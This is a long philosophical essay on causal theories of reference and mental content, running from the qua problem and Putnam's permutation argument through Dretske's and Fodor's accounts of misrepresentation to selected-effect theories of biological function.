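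Samples also accumulate as people keep using a word. Raatikainen imagines aliens secretly replacing all the water on Earth with XYZ overnight. Someone who points at a lake the next morning and says "That's water" is presumably wrong. A hundred years later, the same statement is much less clearly wrong, because by then people have applied the word to XYZ countless times. Devitt's idea that people keep grounding a word in new encounters explained how "Madagascar" came to name the island. It also suggests, plausibly, that "water" would gradually come to apply to XYZ.

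### How a whole community can be wrong

Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and thought of both simply as common deciduous trees. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because other people could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. For example, many people buy and wear gold, but only a few need to know how to test it, and the others can rely on them.

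Samples fix which kind of stuff "gold" applies to. Experts use tests to detect that kind, but the tests can be poor, so the experts can all be wrong about whether something is gold. Putnam described a piece of metal that would have passed every test for gold available to Archimedes, though modern chemists can show that it is something else. Archimedes and everyone he might have consulted would have called it gold, and they would all have been mistaken, because the metal was not the same kind of stuff as most of their samples. Samples can also fix a kind before there are any experts on it. There were no experts on the composition of water in 1750, but Oscar's word "water" already excluded XYZ.

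One could object that this judges Archimedes by our standards. Putnam replied that further experiments could have given Archimedes reasons of his own to change his mind. For example, the odd piece might have separated into two metals when melted, while everything else he called gold did not. He would then probably have doubted that it was gold. But he might instead have said that there are two sorts of gold, and Putnam granted that we cannot be certain that ancient Greek kind words worked as ours do. The rule applies to a community's words only if its members use them for kinds whose nature they might have misjudged.

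### The qua problem

A nugget of gold is also a piece of metal, a sample of a chemical element and a yellow thing. If someone holds it up and says "Let's call this 'gold'", why does the word not apply to copper, which is also a metal, or to lemons, which are also yellow? Putnam's rule does not answer this, because we can apply it only if we already know which sort of sameness is relevant. This is the qua problem, which also arose for names. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to explain what makes it true that the speaker names the nugget *as* gold and not *as* metal.

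Devitt and Sterelny say that, as with names, the dubber must think of the thing under some general category. If the dubber of "gold" thinks of the nugget as a sample of a kind of metal, the word cannot apply to lemons. The category need not single out gold, because the dubber is also in contact with the nugget.

But the explanation now relies on a thought that is already about metals. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, calls this "unexplained intentionality". Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, points out that the repair also brings back the problem of error. Some philosophers think that "kangaroo" would still refer to kangaroos even if they turned out to be angels, but the word would not refer to them if the dubber had to be right in thinking of them as animals.

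Several philosophers have tried to do without the thought. In 1983 Sterelny suggested that the dubber needs, among other things, a reliable ability to recognise members of the kind. Richard Miller objected that anyone who can pick out kangaroos can thereby pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. He proposed instead that the word applies to the kind that gave the speaker this ability. On his view, the animal gave her the ability because it was a kangaroo, not because it was a tourist attraction. Jutronić replies that the animal was both a kangaroo and a marsupial, so the same question arises again.

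Max Deutsch, in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* (2021), went further and called the problem an illusion. Hot acid that breaks a glass beaker does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic. There is nothing mysterious about this, and Deutsch thinks an elephant can likewise cause a dubbing because it is an elephant, not because it is loud.

Papic's reply seems decisive. She takes a property to be causally relevant if the effect would not have happened without it. The heat of the acid passes this test, but so do the shape of the beaker and the thickness of the glass. That is no problem for explaining why the beaker broke, since a breakage can have several relevant causes, but a word with a definite reference needs exactly one kind. The problem is worse for gold. If the nugget had not been yellow and shiny, the dubber would probably have walked past it,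 so there is at least as much reason to say that its colour caused the dubbing as to say that its atomic structure did.

The most useful repair comes from Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, whose account Raatikainen recommends. The people who introduce a word have a range of samples, a range of foils (things the word is not to cover) and some observable properties that the samples share. They guess that some underlying feature helps to cause all of these properties. If there is no such feature, the word may refer to nothing. The foils narrow what the word applies to. If copper is a foil for "gold", for example, the word cannot apply to metals in general. This account explains much more than a single act of pointing could, but somebody still has to treat the copper as a foil, and that appears to involve a thought about what the word is meant to exclude.

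Some kind words are introduced without samples. *Absence of Eka-Elements Samples* (2025) argues for a theory that combines descriptions with causes, using the example of elements that chemists named before anyone had found them. Dmitri Mendeleev, for example, introduced "eka-aluminium" for an element that he expected to fill a gap in his periodic table, and chemists later identified it with gallium. He had no sample, so a description must have done most to fix what the word applied to.

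Devitt later wondered whether the qua problem belongs more to psychology than to philosophy. Jutronić agrees that the answer should come from a theory of the mind and brain, and considers Karen Neander's teleosemantic account the most promising.

### Words that partly refer to two things

The qua problem may sometimes have no answer because the speakers' history does not determine what their word applies to. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that this was true of "mass" as Newton used it.

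Newton held that a body's mass is the same for every observer, and that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. According to relativity, no quantity has both features. A body's rest mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by the velocity does not give the momentum. Its relativistic mass is *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Multiplying this by the velocity gives the momentum, but observers moving relative to one another assign it different values. At a kilometre per second the two quantities differ by less than one part in a hundred billion, so nothing Newton measured could have made his word "mass" refer to one rather than the other.

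It would be strange to say that Newton was talking about nothing, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some description theories imply this. If every term in a scientific theory refers to whatever fits the whole theory, then no term in a false theory refers to anything. It would also be arbitrary to say that "mass" referred to only one of the two quantities. Field proposed that it partially referred to both. A sentence containing "mass" is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "Mass is the same for every observer" are each neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false because each reading makes one of them false. So Newton could state many truths about mass even if his theory contained a definite mistake.

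Devitt extended the idea to names and uses it to describe "Madagascar" while the name was changing bearers. Raatikainen adds that a word's reference can become more definite as people encounter more samples and learn more about the kind. This sort of indeterminacy seems harmless, since there are only a few candidate referents and we can explain why they are tied.

### Shuffling the whole language

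W. V. Quine had argued in 1960 for a more troubling conclusion, that what speakers say and point to may not settle what their words apply to. In his example, a linguist is visiting people whose language nobody has translated. Whenever a rabbit runs past they say "Gavagai", so she writes down "rabbit". But whenever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and brief stages of a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because she cannot point to a rabbit without pointing to some of its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate their word for "same". If she takes it to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", then "rabbit part" fits their answers just as well.

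According to the general thesis, which Nimtz (2005) attributes to Quine and Donald Davidson, every language has indefinitely many fundamentally different interpretations that are equally correct. An interpretation is correct here if it is compatible with all the facts that determine what the language means. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* (2025) gives an example: if the thesis is true, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to a city in England or to a dormant volcano in Africa. Some critics object that the thesis refutes itself, because anyone who states it must already be referring to the city and the volcano. The paper rejects this objection, partly because the thesis does not imply that there is no such thing as reference.

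An argument that Putnam made famous shows how to construct such interpretations. Suppose the world contains only Tib the cat, Rex the dog, and Vix the fox. Tib and Rex are asleep, and Tib fears Rex. Now replace Tib with Rex, Rex with Vix, and Vix with Tib in everything the words pick out.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tib" | Tib | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Vix |
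| "Vix" | Vix | Tib |
| "is a cat" | Tib | Rex |
| "is asleep" | Tib and Rex | Rex and Vix |
| "fears" | Tib, towards Rex | Rex, towards Vix |

"Tib is a cat" is still true, because "Tib" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" now applies to Rex. "Vix is asleep" is still false, because "Vix" now refers to Tib and "is asleep" no longer applies to Tib. "Tib fears Rex" is still true, and so is "Something asleep is not a cat", although it is now true because of Vix rather than Rex. Every other sentence of the language also keeps its truth value, because the names and predicates have all been reinterpreted in the same way.

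This would hold even if the facts were different. If "is a cat" applies to an animal whenever the animal it replaces is a cat, then it applies to Rex because Tib is a cat. If Tib had been a dog, "Tib is a cat" would have been false on both interpretations. So we could not work out what the words refer to just from knowing exactly when every whole sentence would be true.

The result is a serious problem for what *The Price of Inscrutability* calls global descriptivism. On this view, the correct interpretation is the one that makes true as many as possible of the sentences ordinary speakers accept. The shuffled interpretation makes exactly as many of them true as the ordinary one does.

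Putnam used model theory, the branch of logic that studies which interpretations make sentences true, to reach a still stronger conclusion. If a theory is consistent and agrees with every observation anyone could make, and the world contains enough things, then some way of assigning those things to the theory's words makes the whole theory true. Putnam concluded that such an ideal theory could not be false, and he used this against realists, who think that even our best possible theory might be wrong about the world.

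### "Just more theory"

A causal theorist would naturally say that "Tib" refers to Tib and not to Rex because Tib is the animal people were looking at when they introduced the name.

Putnam replied that this is just more theory. No sentence we add can rule out the shuffled interpretation. Suppose we add "Tib is the animal people saw when they introduced 'Tib'". On the shuffled interpretation, "Tib" refers to Rex, but so does "the animal people saw when they introduced 'Tib'", so the sentence is true on both interpretations. Adding "Causation fixes reference" wouldn't help, because the shuffled interpretation would also change what "causation" and "reference" refer to.

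Lewis, Devitt and others answered that causal theorists take causation itself to fix reference, not the word "causation" or an added sentence containing it. A correct interpretation must assign "Tib" to the animal that actually stands in the right causal relation to people's use of the name. The shuffled interpretation fails because Rex does not stand in that relation, even though the shuffled language contains a true sentence that sounds as though he does. Devitt's objection to causal descriptivism rests on the same distinction.

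This reply seems right. If Putnam's argument worked, it would work against any account of what fixes reference, since anyone who offers such an account has to state it in words. But while the reply protects a causal theory from reinterpretation, it does not supply one. People who looked at Tib also looked at parts of Tib, so a causal theorist still has to solve the qua problem.

Shuffled reference is also a definite relation between words and things, and it gives every sentence the right truth condition, so one might ask why the ordinary relation deserves more attention. A causal theorist can answer that only the ordinary relation helps explain how people learn the word "Tib" and why those who want to find Tib look where he is.

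### Natural properties as magnets

Lewis thought that reference depends on how natural properties are, as well as on causation. On his view, a correct interpretation must make speakers' statements largely true and also favor more natural properties over less natural ones. Natural properties mark real similarities between things, and the most natural ones appear in the fundamental laws of physics. All gold has the same atomic structure, so being gold is more natural than being either gold or pyrite (fool's gold). Other things being equal, "gold" therefore refers only to gold, even if people have often applied it to pyrite. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism because natural properties attract the reference of words.

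Magnetism easily rules out the shuffled interpretation, because being a cat is a fairly natural property and replacing a cat in an arbitrary shuffle is not. It may also help with gavagai, if being a rabbit is more natural than being an undetached part of one. It helps less in choosing between gold and metal, since both are natural kinds, and there the theory must rely on how people use the words. Putnam's "just more theory" reply fails here for the same reason as before, because the natural properties themselves, not the word "natural", are supposed to help fix reference.

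Many philosophers find naturalness obscure. Lewis treated it as a basic notion that he could explain by its roles but not define. Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, reviews the complaints and compares magnetism with biosemantics, Millikan's theory that meanings depend on functions that evolution has selected. He judges both by whether they remove indeterminacy, rely on non-linguistic facts that science can study, help us choose between theories of meaning, and allow different theories for different parts of language. He concludes that both remove indeterminacy but biosemantics is slightly better overall, because biologists have a developed theory of selection and nobody has one of naturalness. He still prefers magnetism for areas such as mathematics, where biological functions seem irrelevant.

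Kawczyński is right that biosemantics has closer links to an established science, but his argument that it removes indeterminacy is weak. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that we cannot always say which function a trait has, but replies that the evolutionary facts are determinate even if our descriptions of them are not, and that one interpretation will be the most conducive to survival. But the facts might be determinate and still not favour one interpretation. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, selection involving those creatures will not have favoured responding to hearts over responding to kidneys. Kawczyński says that small differences in selection pressure eventually favour one interpretation, but this may be true only of features that sometimes occur separately.

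The shuffled interpretation is also a problem for biosemantics, because it describes the same people making the same sounds and doing the same things, and so cannot be any worse for their survival. A defender of the theory would have to say that cats, and not whatever replaces them in a shuffle, explain why the word "cat" was useful. This is reasonable, but it assumes that some properties explain things better than others, which is close to what Lewis meant by calling some properties natural.

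## Causal laws as a source of mental content, and the problem of error

The causal accounts of names and kind words rely on thoughts whose content they do not explain. In the late 1970s Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske, both at the University of Wisconsin, set out to explain the content of thoughts by what causes those thoughts. Jerry Fodor shared their aim but became a persistent critic of their solutions.

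### The crude causal theory

Causation looks like a better basis for representation than resemblance does. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it is a photograph only of the twin who stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to introduce Stampe's 1977 paper, which started the modern debate. Resemblance is also symmetrical, as Fodor points out in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). A tiger resembles its portrait as much as the portrait resembles the tiger, but the tiger does not represent the portrait.

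The simplest theory of this kind, which Fodor later called the crude causal theory, is that a type of mental state represents whatever reliably causes states of that type. Let CAT be the type of state Joan is in when she takes something to be a cat. Cats reliably cause CAT in her, so CAT represents cats.

This theory runs into the disjunction problem when Joan takes the fox for a cat. A fox of that size in that light would nearly always have the same effect on her, so small foxes at dusk are among the reliable causes of CAT. The theory therefore implies that CAT represents *a cat or a small fox at dusk* and that her thought is true. By the same reasoning, anything else that might fool her, such as a stuffed toy, would also make her thought true.

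The problem remains even if foxes fool Joan only occasionally because, as Cummins (1989) argues in *Covariance II*, we can make any cause reliable by describing the circumstances in enough detail. Some mistakes are also systematic, as when someone who can't tell shrews from mice takes every shrew for a mouse. Picking the strongest correlation doesn't help either, because CAT correlates better with *a cat or a small fox at dusk* than with cats alone.

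Fodor traces the problem to a difference between causes and truth conditions. A thought can be about a situation that does not exist, but only a situation that exists can cause anything. If a thought's truth condition is whatever situation caused it, the thought must be true.

Some causes of CAT do not involve mistakes. If someone asks Joan which animal purrs, the question will make her think of cats, although she has not mistaken the question for a cat. Thinking about mice may have the same effect. A causal theory therefore has to exclude many causes that involve no mistake, as well as those that do.

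### Why information cannot be false

In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske replaced reliable causation with a stricter relation, which he developed from the mathematical theory of communication. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that something is the case if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is the case is 1, and if the receiver's knowledge alone would make the probability less than 1. Since a theory of content cannot start from what someone knows, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modified version:

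*A state of type R carries the information that C obtains if and only if C does obtain and, under fixed channel conditions, the probability of C given R is 1.*

Channel conditions are the background facts that we hold constant when we ask what information a signal carries. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, for example, and the reading would then be wrong. But if we counted every such possibility, no instrument would carry information, so Dretske sets the probability of these changes at zero. He grants that our choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

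The connection must also be lawful. If the thermometer in Joan's room reads 72 degrees and her neighbour's room happens to be 72 degrees too, the reading carries information only about Joan's room. The reading would have been different if her room had been colder, but not if her neighbour's had.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and that it is large, each with a probability of 0.91, but not that it is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If each of two links preserved a message with a probability of 0.91, the whole chain might preserve it with a probability of only about 0.83. Finally, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red before looking, even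 though the probability is 0.94.

On this definition, there is no false information. R cannot carry the information that C obtains unless C does obtain, however often the two have occurred together. Dretske accepted this result, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But it means that a belief's content cannot simply be the information it carries. When Joan sees the fox, she believes that there is a cat in the garden, but her state does not carry that information.

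A signal also carries too much information to have a single content. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button, but a person can believe one without believing the other. Cohen explains in *Information and Content* that Dretske took the content to be the most specific information, the piece that does not follow from any other piece the signal carries. This rule fails when two facts necessarily go together, because each follows from the other and so neither can be the content.

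### The learning period

Dretske's solution to the problem of error was to let only some occurrences of a state determine its content. He describes a child learning what a bird is. Adults show her birds and other animals and correct her mistakes, until a state in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. That training gives the state its content. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so her belief is false.

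This is a natural picture of how children acquire some concepts, but learning rarely has a clear end. Children use words both correctly and incorrectly long before they have mastered them, and adults continue to learn. Cummins adds that organisms often learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly, in which case there may be no period during which the probability was 1. The proposal also does not explain how an innate state could misrepresent anything. Finally, a child who has seen only pictures of aardvarks can presumably still learn to think about aardvarks rather than pictures.

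Jesse Prinz later gave a special role to whatever first caused a concept to form. Artiga (2012) describes his theory as combining Dretske's ideas with Fodor's. Prinz's approach removes the need to say when learning ends, but the first cause might also be a picture of something rather than the thing itself.

Fodor's main objection is more serious. Suppose only birds caused the state during training, and an airplane causes it the next day. The child's dispositions have not changed, so an airplane would presumably have caused it during training too, if one had flown past. So the training connected the state with *birds or airplanes*, and her belief about the airplane is true.

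Dretske cannot easily dismiss facts about what would have happened, because he relies on them himself. All water contains oxygen, so a child who learns about water receives only samples that contain oxygen. Dretske says that she has acquired the concept of water and not oxygen, because she would not respond if we tested her with air or rust. But the other child would say "bird" if we tested her with an airplane.

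Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected her. Fodor thinks this is the only way to avoid the problem, but that it abandons the theory. The state would then get its content from the teacher's intention to reward responses to birds, not from its correlation with the world, and that intention already has content.

### Favourable conditions

On Stampe's account, a state represents only what would cause it in normal conditions. The rings in a tree stump represent the tree's age because, in normal weather, a tree adds one ring each year. If a drought prevents a ring from forming, the stump misrepresents the tree's age. Similarly, one might say that CAT represents whatever would cause it in an attentive observer, at close range and in good light. Foxes would not cause it in those conditions, so if a fox causes it at dusk, the resulting belief is false.

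Fodor asks what entitles us to treat the weather as a background condition and the tree's age as the thing represented. He compares the tree's rings with the diameter of a coin in his pocket, which varies with both his body temperature and the air temperature. We could say that the diameter represents the air temperature as long as his body temperature is normal, or that it represents his body temperature as long as the air temperature is normal, and nothing favours either choice. We can settle the question for a thermometer only because we know what it is for.

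Even if we could say which conditions are normal, we would still have to explain why a state has the same content in other conditions. Perhaps CAT represents cats in daylight and *cats or small foxes* at dusk. We can use Stampe's theory to work out what Joan's state would have represented in better light, but we have to assume that it represents the same thing now.

It is also hard to describe the right conditions for thoughts without mentioning their content. Cohen points out that a microscope is good for detecting a paramecium, a single-celled organism, but bad for detecting an aardvark. We must therefore know what a thought is about to know which conditions are favourable. A person's existing beliefs matter too, since someone who thinks aardvarks are too small to see will not recognise one even in the best light.

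In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian raises the problem of innocent causes. Thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows, although no cow is present and nothing has gone wrong. Conditions in which only cows could cause thoughts about cows would have to exclude ordinary thinking, and it is hard to see why a biologist or anyone else would call them normal.

This type of theory also implies that nobody can form a false belief in normal conditions. In 1984 Fodor was willing to accept this. He compared it to verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in ideal circumstances, and thought a naturalist had no obvious reason to object.

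### Asymmetric dependence

By 1987 Fodor had a different solution, which he set out most fully in 1990. He stopped looking for conditions that exclude the wrong causes, and claimed that the wrong causes depend on the right one. Following Cohen's statement of the theory, a mental state COW represents cows if:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. Cows sometimes actually cause COW.
3. If anything else actually causes COW, its power to do so depends asymmetrically on the power of cows to do so.

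The law in the first condition may have exceptions, like the laws of geology, so a cow that goes unnoticed in a dark barn doesn't refute it. One causal link depends asymmetrically on another if the first would not exist without the second, but the second would exist without the first.

Suppose Joan sees a horse on a dark night and thinks there is a cow in the field. The horse causes COW because it looks like a cow in that light. If cows could not cause COW in her, a horse that looked like one could not either. But if horses lost this power, perhaps because the farmer had put up a lamp, cows would still cause COW. The horse link depends on the cow link, but not the reverse, so COW represents cows and Joan's thought about the horse is false.

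If COW meant *cow or horse*, neither animal's causal link to COW would depend on the other's. The theory also accounts for things other than cows that cause COW without any error. Milk may make Joan think of cows, but only because cows can too. Fodor therefore does not need a situation in which only cows could cause COW.

The third condition concerns present dependence, regardless of how it arose. A child may learn about cows entirely from pictures, so that cows would never have caused COW in her if pictures had not done so first. Fodor claims that once she has learned, the dependence is reversed, and pictures cause COW only because cows do. Cummins finds this restriction rather ad hoc, but Fodor has an independent reason to impose it. A dog learns to salivate at a bell because food already makes it salivate, yet nobody thinks that salivating means food.

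Fodor offers these conditions as sufficient for content but not necessary, so states that fail to meet them may get their content in some other way. This protects the theory from many counterexamples, but it also means that an account of how a state *could* represent cows might not explain how Joan's state does.

### What makes the dependence hold?

The dependence may not run in only one direction. Cummins uses mice and shrews to raise this problem, but his argument also applies to Joan's horse. Cows and horses both cause COW by having a certain look, so the link from either animal to COW might fail in more than one way.

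| What changes | Do cows still cause COW? | Do horses at night still cause COW? |
|---|---|---|
| The cow-like look no longer causes COW | No | No |
| Cows no longer have that look | No | Yes |
| Horses at night no longer have that look | Yes | No |

When Fodor asks what would happen if cows did not cause COW, he needs us to imagine the change in the top row, not the middle one. When he asks what would happen if horses did not cause COW, he needs the change in the bottom row, because the change in the top row would break both links. Cummins admits that he has no decisive objection to using a different rule for each question, but he doubts that a theory that has to do so still explains why COW represents cows.

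Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, suspects that we judge these cases by relying on what words mean. If people pretending to be soldiers did not cause anyone to say "soldier", he argues, the most likely reason would be that the word meant something else, and then real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. The dependence would therefore run in both directions. Fodor might ask us to imagine a world where people could always spot an impostor, but Putnam thinks such a world is very unlike ours, and that the knowledge needed to spot impostors already requires the ability to refer.

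The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, among others. COW is presumably some pattern of neural activity, and they ask why a horse should be able to produce that pattern only because cows can. Fodor cannot answer that COW means *cow* and Joan mistook the horse for a cow, because he wants to use the dependence to explain what COW means. He could say instead, without mentioning meaning, that horses and cows produce the same look, but then the links from horses and cows to COW both depend on a third link, between the look and COW.

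### Light patterns and electrodes

Fodor's theory faces a version of the distality problem. Suppose, unrealistically, that cows always cause COW by producing one particular pattern of light on the retina. If that pattern stopped causing COW, cows would stop causing it too. But if cows came to look different, the pattern could still cause COW. The link between cows and COW therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between the pattern and COW, so Fodor's theory implies that COW represents the pattern of light.

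Fodor replies, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that no such pattern exists. A person with the right background beliefs can detect a cow from a glimpse, a smell or a sound, so the list of patterns that might cause COW has no end. Fodor holds that a basic mental symbol cannot represent an open-ended list.

This may explain why COW does not represent patterns of light, but not why it represents cows. The patterns that actually cause COW are not cows, so the third condition requires their power to cause COW to depend on cows' power to cause it. It does not seem to, because if cows suddenly looked, sounded and smelled different, they might stop causing COW, while the old patterns would still cause it.

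Adams and Aizawa also point out that an electrode in the right place could produce COW whether or not cows could. The third condition covers only actual causes, so this objection doesn't apply to people who have never had an electrode in their brains. But it would be strange if Fodor's explanation of why a patient's COW is about cows stopped applying as soon as a surgeon stimulated the relevant neurons.

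The theory also cannot distinguish between things that always go together, such as cows and undetached cow parts. Cohen notes that Fodor later tried to separate them by the inferences a thinker draws, and that critics rejected this solution too. Jadeite and nephrite raise a similar problem. When nobody could tell these minerals apart, anything that stopped one from causing the thought of jade would have stopped the other as well. Each mineral's link to the thought depended on the other's, so the theory does not assign the thought to either mineral. It also does not assign the thought to jade in general, because the link with jade depends on the links with the two minerals.

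Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, from 1999, relies only on a thinker's actual record, not on imaginary changes. A basic concept of a natural kind represents the kind whose members cause it in the largest share of the thinker's encounters with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a state that one kind triggers in four of six encounters, another in three of three, and a third in one of four. The state represents the second kind, although the first has triggered it more often. The theory explains Joan's error about the fox, because she recognises most foxes. But if she took every shrew for a mouse and failed to notice a few mice, her mouse concept would represent shrews.

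### Logical words and things that do not exist

Causal theories do best with concepts of things people can see or touch. The concepts expressed by "not" and "plus" have no obvious cause outside the thinker. Causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for content, not necessary, and that logical and mathematical concepts may get their content from their role in reasoning. This is reasonable, but it means that causes explain the content of only some thoughts.

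Excluding unicorns in the same way is less satisfying, since a unicorn would be an ordinary physical thing if there were one. Fodor's use of laws seems to help, because there could be a law that unicorns would cause UNICORN even if no unicorns exist. But the second condition of his 1990 formulation excludes this answer, because it requires unicorns to have actually caused UNICORN. A theorist could drop that condition, or say that UNICORN is a complex state built from simpler ones representing horses and horns. Vulcan is harder, because it was supposed to be an individual planet, and laws connect properties, not individuals.

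Putnam argues that neither treatment works for witches. People have called many different figures witches, from the pagan witches of the Bible to the good witches of Oz, and he doubts that any definition fits them all. If we say instead that witches would cause thoughts about witches if they existed, we are speculating about what beings with magical powers would do, which is outside the scope of any natural science.

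### What causes leave out

All of these theories start from what causes a mental state, or would cause it in other circumstances. But a fox seen at dusk can cause CAT, just as a cat can, and a purely causal theory has no standard by which the fox case counts as an error. To supply one, the theorist needs a reason to treat only some causes as the right ones, and the proposed reasons tend to depend on what the state already means.

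Fodor identified this gap in 1984. He imagined that Mother Nature drew tree rings as a calendar. A ring she drew while tipsy would still represent a year, because it would have the same purpose as the others. A thermometer shows how purpose can determine which cause a reading represents. The height of the mercury in some instruments depends on both temperature and air pressure, and we could use the same tube to measure either. If its purpose is to measure temperature and a change in pressure raises the mercury, the reading misrepresents the temperature.

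But a thermometer has its purpose only because people gave it one. A naturalist needs functions like the pineal gland's, which do not depend on anyone's intentions. Fodor believed in 1984 that there were such functions and that a theory of content could use them, though he later turned against the idea. Dretske came to hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

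## Functions from past selection as a standard that can be failed

A heart can fail to pump blood, although nobody gave it that task. If natural facts alone can determine a heart's task, perhaps they can also make a brain state mistaken. Most teleosemanticists look for these facts in history, such as what earlier hearts did.

### How an effect can explain its own cause

Biologists who say that the function of zebras' stripes is to deter biting flies are often trying to explain why zebras have stripes. Justin Garson points out that this is puzzling, because deterring flies is an effect of the stripes, and effects don't normally explain their causes.

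In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are there because they pump, so only pumping is their function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later literature as a refinement of this idea. Robert Cummins rejected the idea, saying in a passage quoted in *Functional Analysis and Etiology* that what the heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence.

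A heart cannot pump before it exists, so Joan's heart was not caused by its own pumping. But her ancestors' hearts pumped before hers existed, and this kept those ancestors alive long enough to have children, who inherited the genes for building hearts. Past pumping is therefore one of the causes of Joan's heart, and nothing has to act backwards in time.

Wright did not give this answer. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, notes that he refused to reduce "because it pumps" to "because things like it have pumped in the past". Her own definition makes the history explicit. Very roughly:

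*An item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it copies from them, and it exists because they did F.*

Millikan calls such functions proper functions. Organs, words, customs and learned behaviour can all have them, and new items can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them.

Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) gave a narrower definition for physiology. Under this definition, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, directly or through relatives, provided that this help caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ.

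Some critics object that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew about natural selection, so "function" cannot mean a selected effect. Millikan replies that she is explaining what functions are, not what people mean by the word. People could likewise recognise water before they knew that it was H2O. Neander thought it was a mistake to defend the theory by rejecting conceptual analysis, which she considered important in the philosophy of science.

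### Selection for and selection of

Both definitions need a way to separate what an organ was selected for from its side effects. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a toy, described in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011). Two perforated layers divide a cylinder into three levels, and the upper layer has larger holes than the lower one. A child puts in small red, medium blue and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy until all the red balls, and only those, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls, since they ended up at the bottom, but selection *for* being small, since their size let them through and their colour made no difference.

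In the same way, there was selection of organs that thump, but selection for pumping. An organ can still have more than one function, however. Hearts helped Joan's ancestors by pumping blood and so carrying oxygen to their muscles, and there was selection for both. This becomes a problem when philosophers try to say exactly what an animal's brain state represents.

### Why a broken heart still has a function

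If disease leaves Joan's heart unable to pump, the heart still has its function, as the damaged pineal gland does. On Millikan's and Neander's definitions, this is because the function depends on what her ancestors' hearts did, which no disease can change. The standard her heart fails to meet consists entirely of facts about the past.

In Cummins's own theory, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system, as the heart contributes to circulation. This is a good description of how physiologists explain what bodies can do. But Cummins also said that something can function as a pump only if it can pump, so Joan's diseased heart would not have this function and could not fail to perform it. The theory also assigns functions to things that have no purpose, such as clouds, which contribute to the water cycle by making rain.

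Some of Cummins's defenders reply that biologists do not need a notion of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way, so Joan's heart malfunctions because most hearts pump and hers does not. Millikan objects that failure can be typical. Most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, and most sperm never fertilise an egg.

She also asks what puts a diseased heart in the same category as healthy ones. It cannot simply be resemblance, because we could not say how much a can opener that doesn't work must resemble one that does, and a bad can opener designed on a new principle might not resemble any working one. For hearts, a selected-effect theorist can appeal to descent. Joan's heart belongs with the others because the same line of copying produced it, however badly it turned out.

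Millikan argues that we can't avoid history by defining a part's function as what it would do in normal conditions. Her example is a mouse called Amos, who runs away from cats, but not when he is under water or has no oxygen. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then throwing every other mouse into outer space would change what Amos is disposed to do in normal conditions, and he would mainly be disposed to explode. If they are the best conditions for his survival, they include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that we have to consider the conditions in which mice's dispositions actually helped them survive.

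She writes "Normal" with a capital letter for conditions that explain how a device did its job on those past occasions. They need not be common. An egg is a Normal condition for a sperm's success, although few sperm ever reach one. A device that isn't broken can therefore fail because a Normal condition is missing. In the same way, Joan may falsely believe that a fox is a cat even though nothing is wrong with her eyes or brain.

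### Vestigial organs and selection within a lifetime

An emu's wings descend from forelimbs that evolved for flight, but we do not consider them defective just because emus cannot fly. If any past selection could determine function, we would have to. In the 1990s Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection determines function. On their view, flight is no longer a function of emu wings, because it has not helped emus keep their wings for a very long time.

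Selection can continue after every member of a species has a trait, by removing harmful new mutations. But if no mutations arise for a while, there is nothing to select between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal that the trait then keeps its function as long as it remains useful. Capraru (2024), in *Teleological functional explanations*, adds a requirement that the trait contribute to a goal, partly to allow for lost functions. Both amendments are sensible, but they make functions depend on more than a history of selection.

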